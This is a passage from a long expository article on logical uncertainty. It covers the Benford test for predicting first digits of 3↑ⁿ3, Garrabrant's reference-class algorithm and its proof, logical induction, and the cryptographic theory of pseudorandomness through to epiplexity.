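| 10,000 | 0.0149 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.12 |
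| 100,000,000 | 0.00017 | 1.1 |

A deviation in the first row alone would not disqualify the pattern, since a slightly larger c would allow it. But c has to stay the same for every m. If a bias of two percentage points lasts, the c needed grows without limit as m increases, which disqualifies the pattern.

This is a fairly weak definition of randomness, because it concerns only frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that any reasonable definition based on algorithmic randomness would imply theirs. The weakness makes the generalised test harder to pass, because more sets count as irreducible patterns and M has to succeed on all of them. Kosoy's version is based instead on average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs.

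The definition leaves out sentences that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove. A later forum post, *Benford Test with Gaps*, includes them. If the sentences of a pattern look true with probability p, false with probability q and undecidable otherwise, M's answers have to approach the range from p to 1 − q. The post shows that no program can always converge to the more natural target p/(p + q), the share of truths among the decidable sentences. Suppose all three outcomes have probability 1/3, so that the required limit is 1/2, and suppose we replace the nth sentence, whenever it is undecidable, with "φ_n, or M answers below 3/5 at least n times". If M answered below 3/5 only finitely often, only finitely many sentences would change status, so M would still have to converge to 1/2, which requires infinitely many answers below 3/5. M must therefore answer below 3/5 infinitely often. That makes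 every replacement true, so two thirds of the sentences are now true and one third false, and M has to converge to 2/3, which is impossible if it answers below 3/5 infinitely often.

### Does 3↑ⁿ3 really behave like a coin?

The first version of the test, in the forum post *Asymptotic logical uncertainty the Benford test*, used the Ackermann numbers A(n) = n↑ⁿn. The first digit is easy to predict when n is a power of 10, because A(n) is then also a power of 10 and starts with 1. The target probability for a first digit of 1 was therefore 1 for those n and log₁₀ 2 for the rest. The programs in that version output random bits instead of probabilities, and had 2ⁿ steps to produce the first n bits.

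One reader doubted that the test was desirable at every level of computing power, because A(n) is even whenever n is. Garrabrant replied that the test concerns the first digit, and parity has little bearing on that. The reply is reasonable, since the first and last digits of such a number can differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. For example, every 3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7, because powers of 3 end in 3, 9, 7 and 1 in turn and the exponent always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A reader also questioned whether Benford's law holds for A(n), though they were willing to assume it. Garrabrant answered that he believed it does, and that anyone who didn't could substitute another sequence they considered pseudorandom. A follow-up post, *Asymptotic logical uncertainty irreducible patterns*, switched to 3↑ⁿ3 to avoid the exceptions at powers of 10.

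The assumption has two parts, both unproved. The first is that, in the long run, 30.1% of the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 begin with 1. The second is that no quick program can pick out a subset of these numbers with a different share. The proof for ordinary powers of 3 doesn't carry over, because it relies on the even spread of all the multiples of log₁₀ 3, and an extremely sparse subset of those multiples may not be evenly spread.

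The first part is closely related to normal numbers. From n = 2 on, 3↑ⁿ3 has the form 3^(3^e), and its first digit depends on the fractional part of 3^e·log₁₀ 3. Predicting the Benford sentences therefore means predicting remote base-3 digits of log₁₀ 3, as with powers of 2 and binary digits. The much slower-growing sequence 3^(3ⁿ) obeys Benford's law exactly if log₁₀ 3 is normal to base 3, and even that is only a conjecture in *Initial digit of 3^(3^n)*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Of the 88 first digits listed there, 38 are 1s, compared with about 26 expected under the law. This is only weak evidence against the law, because the terms are not independent. The fractional part triples at each step, so once it falls close to zero, the next few terms all begin with 1. Six of the 38 come from one such run. The numbers n^(n^n) fit better. *Initial digit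 of the decimal expansion of n^(n^n)*, also in the OEIS, counts 302 numbers beginning with 1 among the first 1,000 terms, compared with 301 expected.

Proofs are scarce for other fast-growing sequences too. Berger and Hill describe a theorem about sequences made by repeatedly squaring a number and adding 1. If the starting number is drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the sequence obeys Benford's law with probability 1. Nobody knows whether the sequence that starts at 1 (1, 2, 5, 26, 677, ...) obeys it.

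In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the conjecture about 3↑ⁿ3 likely but not too important, since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that satisfies Benford's law could replace 3↑ⁿ3. But the replacement's first digits would also need to have no pattern that a fast program can find. For example, the numbers formed by writing 3ⁿ followed by 3↑ⁿ3 zeros grow even faster than 3↑ⁿ3 and provably satisfy Benford's law, but their first digits are those of 3ⁿ, which a fast program can compute. Proving that a sequence has no such pattern is harder than proving that it satisfies Benford's law.

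## Which algorithm passes the Benford test, and at what cost?

To pass the generalised Benford test, a program has to learn the frequency of each pattern from sentences that a proof search has already settled. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and a discussion group in Los Angeles tried for about six months to find such a program. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes one attempt that looked promising but failed.

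### Rewarding programs for a perfect record

The attempt adapts *Solomonoff induction*, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of predicting a sequence. The method combines all the programs that reproduce the sequence so far, with more weight on shorter ones. Without a time limit it would end up relying on the proof search itself, which gives the right answers but takes far too long. Garrabrant's version therefore limits how long the programs can run. To predict sentence N, it follows three steps:

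1. Work out the answers to the first n sentences, where n is much smaller than N.
2. Draw random programs, with short ones more likely, until one of them quickly gives the right answer to all n sentences.
3. Run that program on sentence N and output its answer.

The programs can flip coins, so the predictor's probability for sentence N is the chance that it outputs "true".

There was a good argument that this would work. Suppose a program does well in general but outputs "true" for half of the Benford sentences. Adding a few lines of code can change that to 30.1%. The extra lines reduce the program's chance of selection by a fixed factor, but its advantage on the Benford sentences keeps growing as the list gets longer, so the improved program should eventually be selected over the original.

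Garrabrant reports that the predictor passes a weak version of the test, in which all the other answers on the list are fixed at "false", but probably fails the full test. A program gets through step 2 only if all its answers are right. Two mistakes are no worse than one, so a program is more likely to get through if its mistakes tend to occur together.

Garrabrant's example uses the Ackermann numbers A(n) from the first version of the test. Write m for the number A(n), and consider two sentences:

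- Link sentence: "A(n) begins with 1 if and only if A(m) begins with 1."
- Benford sentence: "A(m) begins with 1."

A program doesn't have time to find either digit before it has to answer the link sentence. By Benford's law, the link is true with probability 0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.58, so the program should output "true" 58% of the time. The Benford sentence comes much later in the list, when the program has time to compute the first digit of A(n).

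If A(n) begins with 1, the link sentence and the Benford sentence are either both true or both false. A program that repeats its earlier answer gets both right about 47% of the time. A program that outputs "true" for the Benford sentence 30.1% of the time, as it should, gets both right only about 26% of the time. If A(n) doesn't begin with 1, a program does best by reversing its earlier answer.

The programs that remain after step 2 are therefore mostly ones that repeat or reverse their earlier answers, so the predictor gives the Benford sentence a probability of about 0.58 when A(n) begins with 1 and about 0.42 when it doesn't. The correct probability is 0.301 in both cases. The predictor's probabilities average about 0.47, although a comment under the post suggests that the errors average out to the Benford probability. Once the first digit of A(n) is known, it would be sensible to revise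 the probability of the link sentence, but the program has already answered that sentence.

This is an argument, not a proof. The discussion under the post makes it for a list containing only these two kinds of sentence, and Garrabrant saw no reason why the predictor would do better on the full list. Garrabrant also suspected that the same problem would defeat any method that scores whole programs by how many answers they get right and then samples them by score and length.

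### Choosing a reference class

In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the test, and later called it "really hacky and ugly". Each program inside it only picks out a class of sentences and doesn't make predictions. The algorithm searches for a class whose frequency it can use.

To find a probability for sentence N, the algorithm considers all programs of at most log N bits that accept N within T(N) steps. Sentence N belongs to the class that each of these programs defines. The algorithm takes the programs in pairs. In each pair, X is a possible reference class for the sentence, and Y is a class that might expose a different frequency inside X. For each pair, the algorithm does the following:

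1. Go through the sentences up to number N that belong to both classes, in order.
2. Run a proof search on each for T(N) steps, and stop at the first sentence that the search can't settle.
3. Record the number of settled sentences, Q, and the fraction of them that are true, F.

Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias. Suppose half the sentences in a class are true and have short proofs, while the other half are false and have long disproofs. If the algorithm skipped unsettled sentences, it would count mostly true ones, and F would be far too high.

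The algorithm then gives each candidate probability P a score, where lower is better:

$$B_N(X,Y,P)=\max\{K(X),\,D\},\qquad D=\frac{|F-P|}{K(Y)}\sqrt{\frac{Q}{\log\log Q}}$$

K is the length of a program in bits, as before. The objection term, D, measures how strongly Y's evidence counts against P. It equals the constant c that the definition of an irreducible pattern would need to allow a deviation of this size. As in that definition, dividing by the program's length weakens evidence from long programs. The term K(X) similarly penalizes reference classes defined by long programs, since a long enough program could define a class to suit almost any P.

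The output is a value of P that achieves the minimum in

$$\underset{P}{\arg\min}\;\max_{Y}\;\min_{X}\;B_N(X,Y,P)$$

where P can be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each P and each objection Y, the algorithm finds the X that answers the objection best. It then takes the strongest remaining objection to each P, and chooses the P for which this is weakest. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the search as finding one X and testing it against every Y. The formula actually allows a different X for each Y, but the proof works either way.

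### A worked example

Suppose only three programs accept N. The numbers below are invented. Each class lies inside the one above it, so the overlap of any two classes is the smaller class.

| Class | Program length | Settled sentences | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3 bits | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Narrow | 5 bits | 100,000 | 30% |
| Hand-picked | 12 bits | 100 | 90% |

The next table gives the scores of three candidate probabilities against each objection, after the algorithm has chosen the best X. The logarithms are natural.

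| P | Y = broad | Y = narrow | Y = hand-picked | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.1 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

The broad class seems to be strong evidence against P = 0.3, because half of its million sentences are true. With X = broad, the score for this objection would be 41. With X = narrow, the score falls to 5 bits, the length of the narrow program, because 30% of the sentences in the overlap are true. For P = 0.5, no answer to the objection from the narrow class scores as low. The only class that fits P = 0.9 is the hand-picked one, whose program is 12 bits long.

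So 0.3 is the best of the three, but every P from about 0.226 to 0.374 also scores 5, because objections weaker than the narrow program's length don't affect the score. The published code counts up from 0 and keeps the first minimum it finds, so it would output about 0.226. With a hundred times as many settled sentences in the broad and narrow classes, the range would shrink to about 0.292 to 0.308. This dependence on the number of settled sentences is one reason the guarantee applies only in the limit.

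### Why the answers converge

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be a program that recognises its members within the time limit. The proof has two lemmas, both about the case where N belongs to S.

One lemma shows that the right probability survives every objection. Round p down to a multiple of 1/N, call the result P, and answer every objection with X = Z. Since S is irreducible, no Y can pick out sentences from S whose frequency differs from p by more than the definition allows. That keeps the objection term below a constant, apart from a small allowance for rounding. The other term, K(Z), is also a constant. There is therefore a number C, independent of N, such that

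$$B_N(Z,Y,P)<C\quad\text{for every }Y$$

Near the end of this proof, the 2015 and 2016 versions both misprint "B < C" as "B > C". The lemma states "B < C", and the rest of the argument requires it.

The other lemma shows that a probability that stays away from p eventually fails. Suppose P differs from p by at least ε, and take Y = Z as the objection. Any X with C bits or more already has a score of at least C because of its length, which leaves only finitely many shorter programs. Some of these accept only finitely many members of S, so they drop out once N is large. Each of the others picks out an infinite part of S, and the frequency there must approach p. As the proof search settles more of these sentences, Q grows without limit, and

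$$B_N(X,Z,P)\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{K(Z)}\sqrt{\frac{Q}{\log\log Q}}-c$$

The right-hand side eventually passes C for every one of the remaining programs, so no X can rescue P.

The theorem follows because the algorithm outputs the probability with the lowest worst score. At least one probability has a worst score below C, so the output's worst score is also below C. For large enough N, every probability at least ε away from p has a worst score of C or more, so the output must be within ε of p. This is true for every ε, so the outputs converge to p. The algorithm works without being given Z, because it tries every program up to log N bits, which includes Z once N is large enough. If the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern, the algorithm also passes the original Benford test.

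To match the formula, the printed pseudocode should skip any program Y that doesn't accept N. As printed, a single such Y gives every P the worst possible score, and the code returns 0.

### The running time

There are about N candidate values of P, at most about N programs X, the same number of programs Y, and N earlier sentences to check, which makes about N⁴ combinations. Simulating a program for T(N) steps takes about T(N) log T(N) steps, so the total running time is of order T(N)·N⁴·log T(N), which is the limit R(N) in the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues say they didn't try to make the code efficient and that its running time is too long to be practical.

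N is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences, not its length. A sentence 100 bits long, or about a dozen typed characters, can have a position near 2¹⁰⁰. Even with the smallest choice, T(N) = N, the algorithm would need about 3 × 10¹⁵² steps for that sentence. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵.

Even on a faster computer, the algorithm would need examples, because the second lemma applies only after the proof search has settled many members of the pattern. For the Benford sentences, only the first two answers are known, and both are "false". The theorem gives no bound on how large N must be before the algorithm's output is close to 0.30103.

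### Sentences that no proof can settle

The algorithm gives each sentence number a single probability, so it isn't obvious what convergence would mean for one sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues use the "not not" sequences again, because each new sentence means the same as the original but has a larger number, which gives the algorithm more time to evaluate it. The probabilities converge to 1 if the original sentence is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. If it is independent of the axioms, nobody has shown that they converge, because the proof search never settles any sentence in the sequence and so the algorithm gets no data from it.

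Even if the probabilities did converge, the limits might not obey the probability axioms. Those axioms require, for example, that the probability of φ equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ". Probabilities are called *coherent* if they meet this requirement and give 1 to provable sentences and 0 to disprovable ones. The algorithm does not enforce any such relation between the probabilities it gives to related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues called this its main drawback, and in 2015 they left open whether any program could pass the generalised Benford test and have coherent limits.

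The two goals don't contradict each other. As another post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series points out, the Benford test depends only on sentences that the axioms can settle, while the open part of coherence concerns those they can't. But no program can always tell which kind of sentence it has been given, so we can't simply use a separate algorithm for each.

Mixing decidable and undecidable sentences in one pattern causes further trouble, because the count stops at the first undecidable sentence however long the proof search runs. If each sentence has a one-in-three chance of being undecidable, the count gets through only two sentences on average. A program could skip the undecidable sentences by listing them, but its length would have to grow about as fast as the sample. The objection term is divided by the program's length and multiplied only by the square root of the sample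 size, so the list would not help.

The proof therefore doesn't extend to the Benford test with gaps, where the answers must approach the range from p to 1 − q. When Garrabrant wrote *Benford Test with Gaps*, every known way of passing the ordinary test relied on stopping at the first apparently undecidable sentence, and no known algorithm passed the test with gaps. No program can meet the stronger requirement that the answers converge to p/(p + q). Garrabrant also thought that the stopping rule was hindering coherence.

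In November 2015, Garrabrant made progress on these problems by replacing the search over reference classes with a cleaner method based on "sleeping experts", hypotheses that need not make a prediction every day. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, this method failed a stronger version of the Benford test, which Garrabrant solved in January 2016. The stronger version was probably the test with gaps, since the dates and the purpose match.

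In February 2016 Garrabrant noticed that one rule about betting could produce both coherence and success on the Benford test. The rule treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and requires that no gambler with limited starting wealth can make unlimited profits from these prices. If the price stays at 25 cents on a pattern where 30.1% of the sentences are true, a gambler who keeps buying will gain about 5 cents per share. If the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 90 cents, buying both earns a certain 10 cents.

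*Logical Induction*, published in September 2016, turned this rule into a computable algorithm, with the gamblers limited to strategies that run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its probabilities are coherent in the limit, including on independent sentences, and that they approach p on sequences whose truth values look like flips of a coin with bias p. The second theorem covers only decidable sentences, so it doesn't by itself show whether the algorithm passes the test with gaps. The algorithm needs even more computation than the 2016 Benford algorithm. Each day, it combines a growing collection of gamblers into one, then searches through possible lists of prices until it finds one from which the combined gambler can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and give no explicit formula for it, because it depends on details such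 as the order in which the algorithm lists the gamblers. They also proved that no computable function bounds how long each provable sentence takes to reach a price close to $1, because a program could use such a function to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

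## How can the output of a deterministic process look random?

The Benford test treats the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 as random, although arithmetic determines every one of them. Cryptographers precisely defined this kind of randomness in the early 1980s. They needed long strings of random bits for secret keys, but a deterministic computer could produce only bits that looked random.

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, explain the idea with a coin game. One player flips a fair coin and the other bets on it while it is in the air. The bettor wins half the time, even though the laws of motion already determine how the coin will land. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before the calculation is finished. But a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed might win 51% of the time. The coin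 is the same in each case, so Blum and Micali conclude that randomness is relative to a model of computation and an amount of computing resources.

In two older theories of randomness, a deterministic process cannot stretch a short random string into a longer random one, as Goldreich (2008) notes in *Pseudorandom Generators*. In Claude Shannon's information theory, 100 random bits have 100 bits of entropy, and no deterministic calculation can increase that. In Andrei Kolmogorov's theory, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string prints it, so the first trillion digits of pi are not random.

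### Sources that no efficient test can tell apart

Programmers used to judge random-number generators by a fixed list of statistical tests. One popular type of generator repeatedly replaces x with the remainder when ax + b is divided by n. With well-chosen constants its numbers look random, but Joan Plumstead showed that an observer can infer the whole sequence without knowing a, b or n. A generator that passes every test on a list can therefore still fail a new one.

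The remedy was to require success against every efficient test. A test D is a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly with its own coin flips, that reads a string and either accepts it (output 1) or rejects it (output 0). Two families of distributions X_n and Y_n are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every such D, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(X_n)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_n)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. This difference is D's *advantage*.

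Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted ciphertexts that reveal nothing about the message, even to an eavesdropper who knows the encryption method. If each message had only one encryption, the eavesdropper could encrypt "yes" and "no" and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. Their scheme therefore uses random coin flips while encrypting, so each message has many possible encryptions, and no efficient test can distinguish the encryptions of one message from those of another.

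The conjecture about remote digits of pi has the same form. Suppose we pick a random ℓ-digit position n and pair it with the true answer to "is digit n a 7?" The constant estimate of one tenth is unbeatable exactly when these pairs are indistinguishable from pairs of n and a random answer that is "yes" with probability one tenth.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that stretches a random k-bit seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from uniformly random bits. Yao (1982) introduced the definition now in general use. The output distribution can still be very different from the uniform one. With a 100-bit seed and 1,000 bits of output, the generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a truly random string has at most a 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ chance of being one of them. An observer could almost always tell the two apart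 by trying every seed, but that would take about 10³⁰ runs of the generator.

Any efficient program that uses random bits must work about as well with pseudorandom ones. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with a generator's bits, timing it would be an efficient way to tell those bits from random ones.

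Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Reyzin shows in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that they can't exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In that case, an observer reading the output could quickly check, before each bit, whether any seed produces the bits so far followed by a 0, and whether any produces them followed by a 1. Since the output is longer than the seed, at some point only one next bit is possible, and the observer can predict it with certainty.

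### How a test becomes a predictor

Blum and Micali originally used a requirement that sounds weaker, the *next-bit test*. A generator passes if no efficient algorithm that has read the first i bits of its output can guess bit i + 1 noticeably better than a coin flip. Yao proved that any generator that passes this test passes all efficient tests.

The converse is easy, because guessing the next bit and checking the guess is itself a test. For Yao's direction, suppose a test accepts the generator's m-bit outputs more often than random strings, by a margin ε. Let a_i be its chance of accepting a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are fresh coin flips. Then a_0 is its acceptance rate on random strings and a_m its rate on real outputs, so

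$$\varepsilon=a_m-a_0=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}(a_{i+1}-a_i)$$

The m steps add up to ε, so at least one of them is ε/m or more. The strings on either side of that step differ only in whether bit i + 1 is real or random, which means the test is sensitive to that bit. A predictor can use this as follows:

1. Read the first i bits of the output.
2. Flip a coin to get a trial value u for the next bit, and fill the remaining places with coin flips.
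3. Run the test. If it accepts, guess u. If it rejects, guess the opposite of u.

Let c be the test's chance of accepting when the trial bit is right, and w its chance when the trial bit is wrong. Then a_{i+1} = c and a_i = (c + w)/2. The predictor is right if the trial bit is right and the test accepts, or if the trial bit is wrong and the test rejects:

$$\frac c2+\frac{1-w}{2}=\frac12+\frac{c-w}{2}=\frac12+(a_{i+1}-a_i)\ge\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

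For example, a toy generator takes two random bits, a and b, and outputs a, b and a third bit that is 1 only when a and b differ. The test accepts strings with an even number of 1s, so it accepts every output of the generator and half of all random strings, which makes ε = 1/2. Its acceptance rate is 1/2 when the first zero, one or two bits come from the generator and the rest are random, and it rises to 1 when all three come from the generator. The whole advantage therefore comes from adding the third bit, and the predictor built from that step gets this bit right every time.

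In the worst case the advantage is spread evenly. If a test has an advantage of 0.1 on 1,000-bit outputs, the theorem guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.01% of the time. About a hundred strings are enough for the test's advantage to stand out from chance by two standard deviations, while the predictor needs about 100 million guesses. This loss doesn't affect the definition, because m is at most polynomial in the seed length, and an advantage that isn't negligible remains so after division by a polynomial. (Stanford University's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* omits the loss from its statement of the theorem but includes it in the proof.)

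A generator that turns k bits into k + 1 can be run repeatedly to produce a string of any polynomial length. Each run outputs the last bit and feeds the other k back into the generator. Goldreich uses the same technique of swapping bits in one at a time to prove that the resulting string is pseudorandom.

### One-way functions and hard-core bits

The unpredictability has to come from a hard problem. A *one-way function* f is easy to compute, but any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to f(x).

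Modular exponentiation is a candidate one-way function. For example, 5⁹ leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23, and repeated squaring finds this in a few steps. Recovering the exponent 9 from 11 is easy here because there are only 22 exponents to try, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for doing this with large primes on an ordinary computer.

A one-way function can still reveal a lot about its input. If f is one-way, so is the function that maps (x, r) to (f(x), r), even though its output includes half of its input. Unpredictable bits require a *hard-core predicate*, a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) much better than by a coin flip. An efficient reasoner who sees only f(x) can then do little better than assign probability one half to b(x) = 1, even if f(x) determines x completely.

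Blum and Micali found such a bit for modular exponentiation, assuming that it is one-way, and built a generator from it. When f also permutes the strings of each length, the generator applies f repeatedly to a random seed s, giving s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on, and outputs the hard-core bit of each value in reverse order. Anyone who has f(x) can then compute every bit that precedes b(x) in the output. An algorithm that predicted the next bit from the preceding ones could therefore guess b(x) from f(x), which would contradict b being hard-core.

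*A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions* (Goldreich and Levin, 1989) showed that essentially any one-way function can be modified to have a hard-core bit. The modification adds a random string r, as long as the input x, to both the input and the output. The hard-core bit is the inner product of x and r modulo 2. To compute it, we select the bits of x where r has a 1 and check whether their sum is odd. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, the selected bits are 0 and 1, so the inner product is 1.

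The proof turns a good guesser of this bit into a method of finding x. *Lecture 4* (Shah, 2023) builds the method in stages, starting with a guesser that is always right. Such a guesser reveals each bit of x directly, because the inner product equals bit i of x when r has a single 1 in place i. A guesser that is right for 80% of the r's might fail on exactly those strings, so the method instead picks r at random and compares the guesses for r and for r with its ith bit flipped. If both guesses are correct, they differ exactly when bit i of x is 1. Both are correct at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of r finds the bit.

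With a guesser that is right 51% of the time, this guarantees only 2%, and the vote fails. Goldreich and Levin instead build x from left to right and keep a list of possible beginnings. Each beginning gets a score between 0 and 1 that measures how well the guesser's answers fit it, and the scores of all beginnings of a given length add up to at most 1. If the guesser is right for 51% of the r's and wrong for 49%, the true beginning scores at least (0.51 − 0.49)² = 0.0004, and at most 2,500 beginnings of the same length can score that high. The algorithm estimates the scores by sampling, discards the beginnings with low scores, and extends each remaining one by a 0 and by a 1. For a 100-bit x, it ends with a few thousand candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and applying f to each shows which one is right.

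Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. It is easy to prove that a generator yields a one-way function. If G doubles the length of its seed, the function that takes x and y and outputs G(x) must be one-way, because anyone who could invert it could tell G's outputs from random strings. The converse, which Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved by building a generator from an arbitrary one-way function, is much harder.

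### Partly hard problems

Most hard problems are easier than predicting a hard-core bit. An efficient method might answer 90% of a problem's questions correctly, with no efficient method doing better. Russell Impagliazzo's *hard-core set lemma* (1995) shows that such a problem contains a set of questions whose answers look like coin flips to efficient methods.

The lemma is about *circuits*, which are programs for a single input size with any advice built in. Suppose every circuit of a certain size gets a yes-or-no question wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Then there is a set containing at least a fraction δ of all inputs on which no somewhat smaller circuit is right more than ½ + ε of the time. Thomas Holenstein later raised this fraction to 2δ, which is what we would expect if the hard inputs behaved like coin flips. If 20% of the inputs behave like coin flips and the rest are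 easy, a guesser gets half of the 20% wrong, or 10% of all inputs.

To see why Impagliazzo's lemma holds, imagine a game in which one player picks a set of that size and the other picks a small circuit to answer questions from it. If no set were hard, the circuit player would have a good reply to each one. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then provides one random mixture of circuits that does better than ½ + ε on every set of that size. The inputs on which the mixture does worse than this must make up less than a fraction δ, since otherwise they would form a set that defeats it. On all the other inputs, a majority vote of enough circuits from the mixture is right. The vote is therefore wrong on less than a fraction δ, which contradicts the assumption. (The game produces a weighted set, which random sampling turns into an ordinary one.)

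Unlike an irreducible pattern, a hard-core set need not be quick to recognise, so a bounded reasoner may be unable to tell the coin-like questions from the easy ones. If it can't, it has to give them all the same 90% confidence.

*Yao's XOR lemma* concerns what happens when someone combines k independent questions of this kind and asks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If at least one question falls in the hard-core set, its answer is like a coin flip, and so is the combined answer. With a set of size 2δ, all k questions miss it with probability (1 − 2δ)^k, so a small circuit is right with probability at most about

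$$\frac12+\frac12(1-2\delta)^k$$

For δ = 0.1, this is 90% for one question, 55.4% for ten and 50.0007% for fifty. The same formula gives the chance of getting the parity right when k independent guesses are each wrong with probability δ, so computational difficulty combines like ordinary chance in this case. However, the proofs add a small error term, and the smaller it is, the smaller the circuits they cover. They therefore don't always guarantee that a polynomial-time guesser's advantage keeps falling exponentially with k.

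A distribution has *pseudoentropy* of at least h bits if it is indistinguishable from some distribution whose true entropy is at least h bits. For example, the 1,000-bit output of a pseudorandom generator with a 100-bit seed has at most 100 bits of entropy but 1,000 bits of pseudoentropy. The answer to a settled mathematical question can also have pseudoentropy. It has zero entropy once the question is known, because the question determines it. But if every small circuit errs on at least 10% of the questions, then by Holenstein's version of the lemma the answer has about 0.2 bits of pseudoentropy, because the answers to 20% of the questions look like coin flips, which have one bit of entropy each.

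### Betting on a single sequence

These definitions apply to distributions, and no single string is pseudorandom under them, because a test can have that string built in. Jack Lutz's *resource-bounded measure*, from the early 1990s, applies to single infinite sequences and replaces tests with gamblers. A gambler starts with some capital and bets on each bit in turn at even odds. If d(w) is the capital after the bits w, fair odds require

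$$d(w)=\frac{d(w0)+d(w1)}{2}$$

where w0 and w1 are w followed by a 0 and by a 1. A sequence is random for polynomial-time observers if no gambler whose bets take polynomial time to compute can make its capital grow without limit.

Suppose 60% of a sequence's bits are 1s. A gambler who bets a fifth of its capital on 1 every time multiplies that capital by 1.2 after each 1 and by 0.8 after each 0. After 600 ones and 400 zeros, in any order, the gambler has about 560 million times its starting capital.

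If the bets had to be computable but had no time limit, no computable sequence would count as random, because some gambler could compute each bit before betting on it. Limiting the gamblers to polynomial time lets some computable sequences count as random. The binary digits of pi still don't, because a gambler whose time limit is polynomial in the number of bits already seen can compute each digit in advance and double its money at every step.

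Lutz's theory also defines a class of sequences as small if a single polynomial-time gambler can win an unbounded amount of money on every sequence in it. This definition gives a useful meaning to "almost every computable sequence", which ordinary probability theory cannot do because all the computable sequences together have probability zero.

Sequences that defeat these gamblers provably exist, whereas the existence of pseudorandom generators is unproven. One can build such a sequence by listing the polynomial-time gamblers, giving half of a fund to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on, and always choosing the next bit so that the fund as a whole doesn't gain. Since the fund never grows, no gambler can multiply its share without limit. Computing the sequence requires running more and more of the gamblers, so it takes more than polynomial time, but it can take only slightly more.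 A pseudorandom generator is harder to build because it must pass tests that run for longer than it does, and this requires one-way functions.

### Separating noise from structure

Entropy and pseudoentropy measure how unpredictable data are, but not how much an observer can learn from them. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of both for a bounded observer, with machine learning in mind. They consider every program P that can generate samples and compute probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

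$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using its probabilities. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the encoding cost is their *time-bounded entropy*. Uniformly random bits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the right probabilities. A simple repeating pattern is low in both.

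Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to polynomial-time observers. For these observers, its entropy is at least n − 2 − nε, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test has against the generator, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. Finzi and colleagues also show that if f is a one-way permutation, a bounded observer needs more bits in total to predict f(x) and then x than to predict x and then f(x), whereas Shannon entropy is the same in both orders.

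No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information training has put into them. Their simpler method adds up the differences between the prediction error at each training step and the final error. If the error never falls, as with random data, the estimate is near zero. The more rigorous method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the student. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the simpler one.

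One experiment uses cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update according to their own state and their neighbours'. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates under each of three rules, all equally short to write down. They quickly learned rule 15, which is periodic. They made no progress on rule 30, which therefore had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, which had high estimated epiplexity. Among natural data sets, English web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least, with over 99% of their information classed as random.

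These figures depend on how good the networks are. Any model that runs within the time limit gives an upper limit on the *total* of epiplexity and entropy, but a better program that nobody has found might divide the total quite differently. This happened in a further experiment with rule 54. Estimated epiplexity rose with computing power until there was enough for a network that applied the rule step by step, and then it dropped abruptly, because what had looked like a rich set of patterns now had a short explanation. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which guarantees less structure than the experiments seem to find. A follow-up, *Compositional Objectives* (2026), adds that neither estimate naturally gives a signal that takes little enough computation to guide a network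 at each step of its training.

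## What makes a problem hard on typical inputs?

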